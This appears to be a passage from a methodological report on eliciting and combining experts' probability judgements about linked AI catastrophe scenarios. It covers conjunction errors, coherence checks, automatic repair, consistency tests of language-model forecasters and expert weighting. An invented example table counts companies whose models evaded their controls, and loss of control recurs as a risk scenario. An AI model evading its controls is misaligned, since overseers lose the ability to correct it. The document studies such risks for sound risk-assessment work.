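Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. Tversky and Kahneman showed that even professional forecasters can give estimates that break this rule. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked some participants for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The 115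 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Similarly, if one panel judges "catastrophic misuse by 2050" and another judges "thieves steal a model, use it to design a pathogen and cause catastrophic misuse by 2050", the second panel could give the higher probability. The added steps make the story more convincing, even though they exclude every other route to misuse. This is one reason to be careful with AI arguments that involve many conditional steps.

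For this error, researchers have tested remedies. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had also had one. In the basic version, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. Two small changes greatly reduced the error:

| How the researchers asked | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
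| As percentages | 147 | 65% |
| As percentages, with an estimate of the share of men over 55 before the combined question | 159 | 31% |
| As counts out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| As counts, with an estimate of the number of men over 55 before the combined question | 360 | 11% |

The results support getting standalone probabilities first in the session and using counts of possible futures. But the students were judging a survey of real men, and possible futures are harder to picture. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce this error, so the percentages don't show how often AI experts would make it.

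### Confusing joint and conditional probabilities

Some people take "and" to mean "and then". When asked for the probability that loss of control and misuse both happen, they instead judge how likely misuse would be after loss of control. Werner and colleagues credit this observation to Einhorn and Hogarth.

When Tversky and Kahneman asked in their heart-attack problem what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. Students who had made the error in the original version estimated on average that 45% of all men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. So these students were not simply answering the conditional question, although Tversky and Kahneman suggest that thinking about it may have raised their estimates.

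Confusion between joint and conditional probabilities can be hard to detect with AI scenarios. An expert who considers two 10% scenarios independent, but gives the conditional probability when asked for the joint one, will answer 10%, which implies that the two catastrophes always happen together. The reverse mistake can make a strong positive link look negative.

The recommended remedies are to explain the difference during training and to discuss how the events are related before asking for numbers. Filling in the two-by-two table should also help, because the expert can see that futures with both catastrophes are only some of the futures with loss of control.

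### Seeing expected links and counting only joint cases

Experts can also see a link because they expect one. In research published in 1969, Chapman and Chapman found that clinicians reported nonexistent links between symptoms and personality characteristics. Later researchers found the same kind of error in other settings. A mistaken belief about causes or a recent case that comes easily to mind can produce it.

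Suppose an AI expert believes that careless companies have both security breaches and models that evade their controls. The expert looks at these invented records for 100 companies:

| | Model evaded controls | No evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| No breach | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Models evaded controls at 40% of the companies with a breach and at 40% of those without one, so the records show no link between the two problems. The 24 companies with both problems only seem to confirm one.

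Focusing on the top-left cell is a common error known as the "cell A strategy". In 1963 Smedslund told medical experts which patients had a symptom and which had a disease, then asked how the two were correlated. Werner and colleagues describe this and later experiments as showing that people give too much weight to cases where both are present. People tend to give the least weight to cases with neither.

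This shortcut is partly reasonable when both events are rare. If each happens in 1% of cases and they are independent, they should occur together only once in 10,000 cases, so even one joint case is informative. Breaches and evasions are common in the example, so the shortcut fails there.

The recommended remedies for both errors are to give experts relevant statistics and some counterexamples, train them in probability, and explain when joint cases are especially informative. For AI, an analyst can draw the statistics and counterexamples from incidents that might precede a catastrophe, and the briefing document should include cases where only one problem occurred. For the catastrophes themselves, the facilitator can ask each expert to describe one future with loss of control but no misuse, and another with misuse but no loss of control.

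### Adjusting too little or too much

People often change their estimates too little when they receive new evidence. In a 1970 experiment, DuCharme asked participants how likely a person of a given height was to be male or female, and they tended to underestimate the number of tall men and overestimate the number of tall women. An expert might likewise raise the probability of misuse only slightly on learning that loss of control happened, even though their own sketch shows a strong shared cause. Werner and colleagues pass on a recommendation to split the question in two. The expert first gives the odds of misuse without knowing whether loss of control happened, then judges how many times more likely loss of control would be if misuse happened than if it did not.

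With measurable quantities, people can adjust too much. If the correlation between men's weight and height is 0.5, the best guess for a man one standard deviation above average weight is half a standard deviation above average height, but people usually guess closer to a full standard deviation. An expert might similarly assume that a company in the top tenth for speed of development is also in the top tenth for danger. The suggested remedy is to start with the average and spread for all companies, judge the individual company, and then move that judgement back towards the average. Both of these remedies are recommendations too.

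### Experts with something to gain

Experts may also skew their answers out of self-interest, wishful thinking, or pressure from colleagues and employers. Werner and colleagues don't consider these motives any different for linked probabilities than for single ones. But questions about links give experts an extra way to favour their own field. A researcher who works on loss of control can give loss of control and misuse a modest 10% each, then claim that preventing loss of control would cut misuse to 5%. A biosecurity researcher has a reason to say that misuse would stay at 10%, and an AI company's employees may prefer to believe that the company's existing safeguards cover both scenarios.

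One standard remedy is a scoring rule, which rewards experts so that they do best on average by reporting what they believe. This requires an outcome to score against, and nobody can collect a reward after human extinction. Rewards also do little to correct honest mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman offered some students $25 if a sequence of die rolls they had chosen came up. One sequence contained a shorter one, so it could not be more likely to appear than the shorter one. Yet 65% of the students playing for real money chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those making the choice hypothetically. When the researchers showed another 88 students an argument for each of the two sequences, 76% picked the correct argument, so explanation seems to have helped more than money in this case.

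Other precautions are worth taking even without experimental support. The analyst can ask experts to declare their employers and funders, keep individual answers anonymous, and have each expert make the best case for a scenario from another field. The analyst can also compare answers by field. If only loss-of-control researchers say that solving their problem would greatly reduce misuse, readers should be told. The split could reflect self-interest, but these researchers may also know more about what thieves could do with a stolen model. Their written reasons are the best evidence of which explanation is right.

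## Checking whether the answers are consistent

Experts who avoid all the errors in the last section can still give numbers that contradict each other. The analyst should check for this before the session ends, while the experts can still explain their answers.

A set of answers is coherent if at least one joint distribution could produce all of them. For two scenarios, this means that the two-by-two table can be filled in with non-negative probabilities that reproduce every answer. The checks don't require knowing what will happen, so they work even for catastrophes that have never occurred.

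Suppose an expert gives these answers about loss of control (A) and misuse (B):

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| P(A) | 20% |
| P(B) | 30% |
| P(B \| A) | 60% |
| P(B \| not A) | 30% |

### The checks in order

The analyst can start with the limits on joint probabilities. The expert's answers make P(A and B) 20% × 60%, or 12%, which is below the smaller standalone probability and so is possible. Dividing the limits by P(A) gives the range for a conditional probability:

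max(0, (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A)) ≤ P(B | A) ≤ min(1, P(B) / P(A))

Putting "not A" in place of A shows that P(B | not A) must lie between 12.5% and 37.5%. The expert's 30% passes too.

Next comes the law of total probability, which says that the standalone probability of B is an average of its two conditional probabilities:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

Here the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36%, but the expert said 30%. Each answer is possible on its own, but the four together are inconsistent. If the expert keeps the other three, P(B | not A) must be (0.30 − 0.12) / 0.8, or 22.5%. Anyone who thinks that loss of control would make misuse more likely must also think that its absence would make misuse less likely. The 1968 cross-impact program also violated this rule.

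Bayes' rule then compares the two directions of a link:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Both sides equal the joint probability, so an expert who keeps the first three answers must give P(A | B) as 12% / 30%, or 40%. An answer of 60% would suggest that the expert had confused P(A | B) with P(B | A).

Answers about three scenarios can clash even when every pair passes. Suppose loss of control, misuse and accidental war (C) each happen in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. The expert says that misuse happens in 80 of the futures with loss of control, and war in 70 of them. At least 50 futures must then contain all three, because 80 and 70 add up to 50 more than the 100 available. An expert who says that misuse and war coincide in only 20 futures has contradicted those answers. In general, the probability of all three must be at least as large as each of these:

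- 0
- P(A and B) + P(A and C) − P(A)
- P(A and B) + P(B and C) − P(B)
- P(A and C) + P(B and C) − P(C)

P(A and B and C) also cannot exceed any of the three pairwise joint probabilities or the quantity 1 − P(A) − P(B) − P(C) + P(A and B) + P(A and C) + P(B and C). If no number satisfies all these limits, the answers are incoherent.

Correlations have a similar limit. If A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.28:

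r(B, C) ≥ r(A, B) × r(A, C) − √((1 − r(A, B)²) × (1 − r(A, C)²))

If A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. B and C are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of A, which puts them about 74 degrees from each other, and the cosine of that angle is 0.28. For yes-or-no events, the minimum can be much higher. If all three scenarios have a 10% probability, correlations of 0.8 mean that A and B both happen in 8.2% of futures, as do A and C. B and C must then both happen in at least 6.4% of futures, so their correlation is at least 0.6.

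For longer lists, software can look for a joint distribution that fits every answer, using the same kind of search that Salo and colleagues use for total risk.

### Questions that expose a clash without leading the expert

Three answers are enough to fill in a two-by-two table, so three alone rarely reveal a contradiction. For each important pair, the analyst needs to ask at least one redundant question, such as P(B | not A) or P(A | B).

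Asking for the probability of both an event and its opposite can be too easy a consistency check. People often say 50% to mean that they have no idea, and somebody who answers 50% to both questions looks perfectly coherent. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, call the resulting cluster of answers the "fifty–fifty blip". Their results improved when they left that check out.

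*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) found that coherence was a better sign of knowledge when related questions were asked far apart. It reanalysed data from two experiments in which 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. One group answered the four questions in a row. The other answered one question on every topic before returning to the first topic. When the questions were far apart, students who knew the answer stayed coherent without trying, while the others could not easily match numbers they had given 60 questions earlier.

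An AI panel won't answer 240 questions, but the analyst can put questions about other scenarios between P(B | A) and P(B | not A). The redundant question should use the same definitions as the others, not mention earlier answers, and come before the expert sees any limits or tables. Software can prevent contradictions by blocking impossible answers, but this also hides them from the analyst, which is another reason to record a rough answer first.

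Small inconsistencies may only reflect rounding. An expert who rounds an answer of 22.5% to 25% implies that misuse has a 32% chance overall instead of 30%. The inconsistency in the example is slightly too large for rounding to explain. Even if the expert rounded all four answers to the nearest five points, the conditional answers imply a P(B) of at least 32.75%, while an answer of 30% could have been rounded from at most 32.5%. Asking the same question twice in different words also helps, because it shows how much the expert's answers vary even when the question's meaning stays the same.

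### Returning the clash to the expert

The law of total probability shows that the four answers clash but not which one is wrong. The analyst can describe the problem without suggesting a solution:

> You gave misuse a 30% chance overall, 60% if loss of control happens and 30% if it does not. You also gave loss of control a 20% chance. Your last three answers imply a 36% chance of misuse overall, not 30%. Which of the four numbers fits your view least well?

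The expert could sensibly change any of three answers, and the choice affects both the link and the total risk. The last row shows an automatic repair for comparison.

| What changes | P(B) | P(B \| A) | P(B \| not A) | P(A \| B) | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse without loss of control | 30% | 60% | 22.5% | 40% | 38% |
| Misuse overall | 36% | 60% | 30% | 33% | 44% |
| Misuse given loss of control | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 44% |
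| All four answers, automatically | 33% | 59% | 27% | 34% | 41% |

An expert who lowers P(B | not A) had probably forgotten that the absence of loss of control is also evidence about misuse. One who raises P(B) may have first estimated it without counting misuse that follows loss of control. One who lowers P(B | A) to 30% no longer believes the two are linked. If the expert can't decide which estimate to change, asking for P(A | B) may help, because each change implies a different value for it.

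### When the expert has answered a different question

The question may also cause the inconsistency. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 40% chance of a race between AI developers. In a race, loss of control has a 50% chance and misuse a 60% chance, and neither affects the other. Without a race, loss of control cannot happen and misuse has a 10% chance.

These beliefs give P(A) = 20%, P(B) = 30% and P(B | A) = 60%, since loss of control would be proof of a race. If the expert learns that loss of control did not happen, they should lower the probability of misuse to 22.5%. But if somebody prevents loss of control and the race goes on as before, the probability of misuse stays at 30%. An expert who answers 30% when asked about the observed condition has given the correct answer for the imposed condition. Changing that answer to 22.5% to make it consistent would discard a sound judgement about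 the effect of prevention.

The law of total probability doesn't apply to such a mixture of answers, and it can fail even when both conditions are imposed. Suppose instead that loss of control always leads to misuse during a race but never does otherwise, and that misuse has no other cause. If the chances of a race and of loss of control are still 40% and 20%, misuse has a 20% chance. If somebody made loss of control happen in every future, misuse would follow in the 40% with a race. If somebody prevented it, there would be no misuse. Weighting these answers by the 20% chance of loss of control and the 80% chance of avoiding it gives 8% instead of 20%, because loss of control actually happens only during a race, when it always leads to misuse.

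Answers under an imposed condition need their own checks. The limits from the two-hazard example still apply. Unless preventing A also changes B, the remaining risk of B lies between the chance that B happens without A and the chance of at least one catastrophe. In the example with a 30% risk of misuse, that range is 18% to 38%. The analyst can also ask for the risk of B with A prevented, first assuming a race (60%) and then assuming no race (10%). Weighted by the chance of a race, these average 30%, which should match the expert's direct answer. This second check, called the back-door adjustment, works only if the race is the only cause that A and B share.

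### Automatic repair

An analyst who cannot go back to the expert can replace the answers with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. In the worked example, this changes all four answers slightly and lowers P(A) to 19%.

The method has a mathematical guarantee, proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007). For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, while no set beats a coherent one in every outcome. The proof covers a broad class of scoring rules that reward honest answers, including the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better.

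Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance to misuse with a stolen model but only 10% to misuse of any kind. The nearest coherent answers are 20% for both. The table adds up the squared errors on the two answers:

| What happens | Original answers | Repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse with a stolen model | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Misuse without a stolen model | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| No misuse | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The repair lowers the total in every row, but it can make a single answer worse. If there is no misuse, the expert's original 10% for misuse was better than the repaired 20%. The guarantee also depends on the constraints involving only addition and subtraction. Collins and colleagues note that conditional probabilities add constraints that involve multiplication, but they still repaired such answers using more general software.

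The result also depends on how the analyst measures "nearest". Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, consider measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on logarithms and gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. If the expert had given 10% to misuse with a stolen model and 0.1% to misuse overall, an analyst using the squared measure would change both to about 5%, while one using a version of the logarithmic measure would change both to about 1%. The choice of measure could therefore change the estimate for a rare catastrophe fivefold.

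Finding the nearest coherent set can take too long when there are many related events. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues instead adjust a few related answers at a time to make them coherent, and repeat this until the numbers stop changing. Their program took about ten seconds to process forecasts of 1,598 stock-market events. The answers within each small group become coherent, but the whole set may not. Their later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, also lets experts skip questions, which would suit a panel whose members each know only part of the subject.

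Automatic repair doesn't use the expert's reasons, and the best evidence that this matters comes from language models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 questions and many logically related ones. Moving its answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. They then trained a smaller model to reconcile the answers after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning, and the improvement rose to 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the smaller model improved the score by 2.7%. Human experts may differ, but they also have reasons that can't be seen in their numbers.

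Inconsistent answers should first go back to the expert. Automatic repair is suitable for leftover rounding errors and for experts who are no longer available. The record should include both the original and repaired answers, since a large repair suggests a problem with the question or the expert.

### Coherent answers can still be wrong

Passing every check is compatible with knowing nothing. Suppose two people estimate the probabilities in the last section's practice question about houses:

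| | Truth | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Power cut | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Power cut, if flooded | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Power cut, if not flooded | 15.6% | 50% | 20% |

The person who always says 50% is coherent. The other person's conditional answers imply a 24% chance of a power cut, which differs from their direct answer and so breaks the law of total probability. Yet this person is wrong on only one question, by four points.

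Checking consistency is more useful if coherent people also tend to be more accurate. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent relationship between the two. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies had too few participants and measured coherence and accuracy in ways that were hard to compare. Later research found that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, were also more coherent than other forecasters.

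Repairing each person's answers has also improved accuracy in practice. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used forecasts from 160 people about stocks, the economy, basketball games and Houston house prices and pollution. Repair lowered the average person's Brier score by 9% to 19% across five data sets. In all five, it also widened the gap between the average probability people gave to true events and to false ones. This second result is more informative, because the theorem implies some improvement in Brier score but doesn't cover the gap. In two data sets, though, the repaired Brier scores were 0.273 and 0.257, still worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

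Coherence weighting gives more coherent people more influence on the group's estimate. The analyst measures the distance d between a person's original and repaired answers, then might give that person a weight of e^(−βd). A larger β penalises incoherence more. Karvetski and colleagues combined repair with weighting and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins and colleagues repaired everybody's answers first to isolate the effect of weighting. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% on the general-knowledge questions, and by up to 38.0% in a task where 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two invented species of turtle.

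Those figures are the best results from many combinations of group size and weighting formula. In the turtle task, participants could calculate the right answers with Bayes' rule, so coherence and accuracy were almost the same skill. In the general-knowledge task, coherence helped to identify people who already knew the facts, but nobody already knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Coherence on one general-knowledge topic was also a poor guide to accuracy on others, so passing the checks on practice questions is little reason to give an expert's answers about AI extra weight. Strongly favouring coherence can also give more weight to the wrong people. Four participants in the turtle task answered 50% to everything, and in some large simulated groups the averages that gave coherence the most weight became less accurate because they included such people.

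Real forecasts provide some support for weighting people by coherence. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by measures of their likely credibility, including coherence, made the repaired forecasts significantly more accurate. But an election resolves within months, and people could consult polls. For a panel of ten experts on AI catastrophes, the evidence supports asking more questions when an expert's estimates are incoherent, but not using a formula to weight each expert by coherence.

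### Consistency tests on language models

Analysts can test language model forecasters more thoroughly than human ones, because a model can answer every question in a separate session, with no memory of its earlier answers, and doesn't get tired.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on ten consistency rules, including the limits on joint probabilities and the law of total probability. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. A violation counted if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the rule linking joint and conditional probabilities in 41% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another. They broke the law of total probability in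 47% and 45% of cases, respectively.

Models that broke the joint-and-conditional rule more severely also made worse forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 between the size of the violations and the Brier score on the two sets. For the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. The comparison covered few models, and better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues repaired a model's answers automatically, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. The theorem allows for this because it guarantees a better total score across all the related questions, but not on the one question the analyst cares about.

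Newer models do much better on some checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records, such as a machine's inspection log, and asked for the probability of an event both directly and through its possible causes. The two estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was several times larger for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate answers that merely varied from those that stayed inconsistent. GLM 5.3's answers mostly varied, so averaging several of them would help, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers stayed inconsistent, which asking again would not fix.

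Within each model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Part of this is automatic, because when two routes give different answers, at least one must be wrong. But the two most consistent models still had errors three to four times as large as their inconsistencies, partly because some records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

Other tests have found weaknesses that depend on the type of question. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated a combination of events as likelier than one of its parts in at most 10% of English-language cases, but reversed the expected order between smaller and larger doses of a cause in 28% to 33%. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast stock returns and found more incoherence when the events had richer logical links. Adding irrelevant details could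 increase the incoherence tenfold. Both findings matter for AI scenarios, which have many logical links and usually come with a long briefing document. Analysts should therefore check a model on their actual questions, with the full briefing included, even if it scored well on a published test.

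## Combining experts and testing their accuracy

Experts on a panel will disagree with each other even when each one's answers are consistent. Analysts often average the answers, sometimes giving certain experts more weight. This is simple enough for a single scenario, but with several scenarios, averaging can create a dependence that none of the experts believes in.

### How averaging creates dependence

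Suppose one expert gives loss of control (A) and misuse (B) a 10% chance each, another gives them 50% each, and both think the two scenarios are independent.

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(B \| A) | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Average of their two-by-two tables | 30% | 30% | 13% | 43% | 47% |
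| Average standalone probabilities, assuming independence | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% | 51% |

The average joint probability is 13%, but two independent scenarios at 30% would both happen only 9% of the time. The averaged table therefore implies that learning of loss of control should raise the probability of misuse from 30% to 43%. For two equally weighted experts who each think the scenarios are independent, the gap is a quarter of their disagreement about A times their disagreement about B:

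¼ × (50% − 10%) × (50% − 10%) = 4%

If the expert who worried more about loss of control worried less about misuse, averaging the two experts' forecasts would create a negative link between the two risks.

Whether this is an error depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose they disagree about something general, such as how fast AI will advance, so that one of them is right about both scenarios. An analyst who can't tell which should start by giving each a 50% chance of being right. The second expert thought loss of control was five times as likely as the first did, so if loss of control happens, the chance that the second expert is right rises to 83%. The probability of misuse is then 83% × 50% + 17% × 10%, or 43%. In this case, the link between the scenarios fairly reflects the analyst's own uncertainty. But if the experts disagree about the two scenarios for unrelated reasons, either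 could be right about one and wrong about the other, and 9% is the better estimate of the chance that both happen.

Even a justified link of this kind does not show what prevention would achieve. In the averaged table, the risk of misuse falls to 24% when we learn that loss of control did not happen. If both experts think that preventing loss of control would leave misuse unchanged, the average answer for the imposed condition is 30%. An analyst who used 24% instead would count a reduction in misuse as a benefit of work on loss of control, though neither expert expects one.

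Wagner (2011) notes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended that a combined estimate keep any independence on which all the experts agree. Werner and colleagues consider this requirement questionable unless there is a structural reason for the independence. The analyst has a reason to keep two scenarios independent if all the experts' causal sketches show no path between them and no common cause, but not if each expert's joint probability merely happens to equal the product of the individual probabilities.

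### Alternatives to averaging the tables

One alternative is to average the inputs to a model and calculate everything else from them. Dietrich and List propose a general version, in which a group first combines its probabilities for basic events and then uses these to constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. The common-cause model's inputs are basic judgements of this kind.

Averaging inputs can also lead to odd results. Suppose two experts give these coherent answers:

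| | P(A) | P(B \| A) | P(B \| not A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Second expert | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Average of each column | 30% | 50% | 10% | 16% |

The averages in the first three columns imply a 22% chance of misuse, which is higher than either expert's estimate and contradicts the 16% in the last column. The first expert thinks loss of control is unlikely but would make misuse very likely, and the second thinks the reverse. Averaging each column separately combines the more worrying half of each view. The analyst should therefore average either whole tables or the inputs to a model, without mixing the two, and check whether the result falls outside the range of the experts' totals.

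*Opinion Pooling*, a survey of ways to combine opinions, also covers multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. For two experts, the analyst takes the square root of the product of their probabilities in each cell of the two-by-two table, then rescales the cells so they add up to 100%. In the opening example, this gives each scenario a 25% chance and both together 6.25%, so they remain independent. With more scenarios, this method, too, can fail to preserve independence. It also gives every expert a veto. If one thinks that loss of control would rule out misuse, the combined chance of both happening is zero, whatever the others believe.

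The analyst can also report each expert's estimate separately. The first pair of experts put the total risk at 19% and 75%, and a reader who sees only the 47% average would not learn how much they disagree. A government that would halt a project at a 15% risk of catastrophe doesn't need to combine these estimates, because both are above the threshold.

For AI scenarios, averaging the experts' whole tables is a reasonable way to estimate total risk. Averaging their model inputs suits comparisons between actions, because it doesn't add links that come only from disagreement among the experts. Each expert's separate results should appear beside either average.

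### More experts or more methods

Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, tested how much averaging improves estimates of correlation. They averaged answers from several people, answers that one person gave to several forms of question, and combinations of the two. Adding people and adding forms of question both improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but adding people generally helped much more. Averaging more answers also made accuracy less variable, which reduced the risk of a very bad estimate. An analyst who already has enough forms of question to check consistency should therefore recruit another expert rather than add another form, if there is time for only one.

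*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* reports that when experts give single best guesses, a few of their errors can be so large that adding experts makes the average worse. Adding experts did help when they gave probability distributions. A probability can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, but the error in a ratio has no upper limit. If nine experts say that loss of control would double the risk of misuse and a tenth says it would multiply it by 100, the average is nearly 12. It is safer to convert ratios into probabilities before averaging.

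Winkler and Clemen got the greatest improvement by averaging only the people who did best individually. To identify those people, an analyst needs questions with known answers.

### The Classical Model

A seed question is one whose answer the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the expert does not. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, uses seed questions to weight experts. Researchers have applied it to many subjects, including sea-level rise. It has four steps:

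1. For each seed question and each real question, the expert gives a value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below.
2. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's range, nine in the lower part, nine in the upper part and one above it. If the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, the score is only 0.006.
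3. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

A course exercise, TU Delft's *Computing the Combined score (2)*, gives scores for three experts on Dutch eating habits. Without a cut-off, their weights would be:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
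|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.001 | 1.19 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| Expert 2 | 0.608 | 0.18 | 0.109 | 42% |
| Expert 3 | 0.327 | 0.46 | 0.150 | 58% |

Expert 1 gave the narrowest ranges, but they fit the true values so badly that this expert gets almost no weight. Expert 3 gets more weight than the better-calibrated Expert 2 because Expert 3 gave narrower ranges.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 professional studies since 2006 that used the model, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to seed questions. No method of scoring dependence has nearly as large a record. The fairest tests of such weights set them with some seed questions and score them on others, because weights chosen to fit one set of answers will look good on that set.

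### A score for judgements of dependence

An expert could give excellent ranges for every quantity and still be wrong about how the quantities vary together. Oswaldo Morales Nápoles and Daniël Worm developed the dependence calibration score to measure this separately. It compares the expert's correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of quantities, with the true one.

An earlier idea was to compare the matrices' determinants. A determinant summarises a correlation matrix in one number, from 1 for no correlation to 0 for a perfect link. But very different matrices can have the same determinant. *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, by Morales Nápoles, gives an example in which three quantities with correlations of 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80 have the same determinant as three with correlations of 0, 0 and −0.99.

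The dependence calibration score instead uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The air-pollution experiment described earlier used the same distance. If R₁ is the true matrix, R₂ is the expert's, and vertical bars mean the determinant, then

score = 1 − √(1 − |R₁|^(1/4) × |R₂|^(1/4) / |½R₁ + ½R₂|^(1/2))

A perfect match scores 1. If two quantities have a true correlation of 0.5, an expert who answers 0.1 scores 0.84, one who answers 0.9 scores 0.63, and one who answers 1 scores zero. The first two answers are equally far from the truth, but overstating a strong link lowers the score more.

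This formula assumes that a Gaussian copula describes the dependence. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. A Gaussian copula leaves out tail dependence, a link between extreme values that an ordinary correlation may miss. Analysts who care about extremes need to use a different copula and ask about the extremes directly.

Evidence is mixed on whether weighting experts by this score improves a group's estimate. In the air-pollution experiment, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues weighted experts by the score and dropped the weakest. Among the experts who gave correlations for the real data, this raised the group's score from 0.66 with equal weights to 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the best individual. Among those who gave conditional probabilities for the same data, the score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. The researchers used the same correlations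 to set the weights and to score the result, which biases the comparison in favour of weighting.

In their study of tributaries of the Meuse, Rongen and colleagues found that equal weights and performance weights scored almost the same (0.439 and 0.437), partly because all seven experts had done well. Performance weights became useful when the researchers added an imaginary expert who did badly. They also searched for the weights that would have worked best, and these gave a large share to the expert with the lowest score. That expert had overestimated the correlations while others had underestimated them, so the errors cancelled out. Experts' individual scores don't measure whether their errors will offset each other in this way.

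### Skill with quantities and skill with dependence

Three small studies, with 29 experts in total, suggest that analysts can't assume the Classical Model's best experts are also the best judges of dependence. One set of weights may therefore not be suitable for everything.

The clearest mismatch is in the air-pollution experiment. In one group of seven, Expert F was so much better calibrated on single quantities that the Classical Model would have given this person all the weight. But Expert F scored only about 0.1 on dependence in both data sets. Expert G, who had the best dependence score of all 14 experts, would have received none of the weight.

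In *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement*, Morales-Nápoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017) asked eight experts about rainfall in the Netherlands. The Classical Model gave 70% of the weight to one expert, who was among the worst on dependence, and 30% to another, who did well on both single quantities and dependence. The researchers also asked what share of the longest 5% of showers were among the heaviest 5%. The weighted answer was 30%, about half the true figure. But the best individual calibration score was below 0.001, so even the experts ranked highest on single quantities did badly on them.

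The Meuse study found a weak positive rank correlation (0.21) between experts' accuracy on single quantities and their accuracy on dependence. With only seven experts, that is easily consistent with no relationship. One expert came second on dependence despite being among the worst on single quantities, but the two who did best on single quantities came first and third on dependence.

The studies show that a high score on single quantities does not guarantee good judgement about dependence, so an analyst who wants to weight experts' conditional answers should test them on conditional questions. The studies are too small to show that the two skills are unrelated.

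### Conditional forecasts that resolve

AI catastrophes have no outcomes to score, so an analyst has to test experts on something else, such as conditional questions about events in the next year or two. Metaculus (2023), a forecasting website, introduced "conditional pairs" for this kind of question. In each pair, forecasters predict a child event twice, once assuming that a parent event happens and once assuming that it does not.

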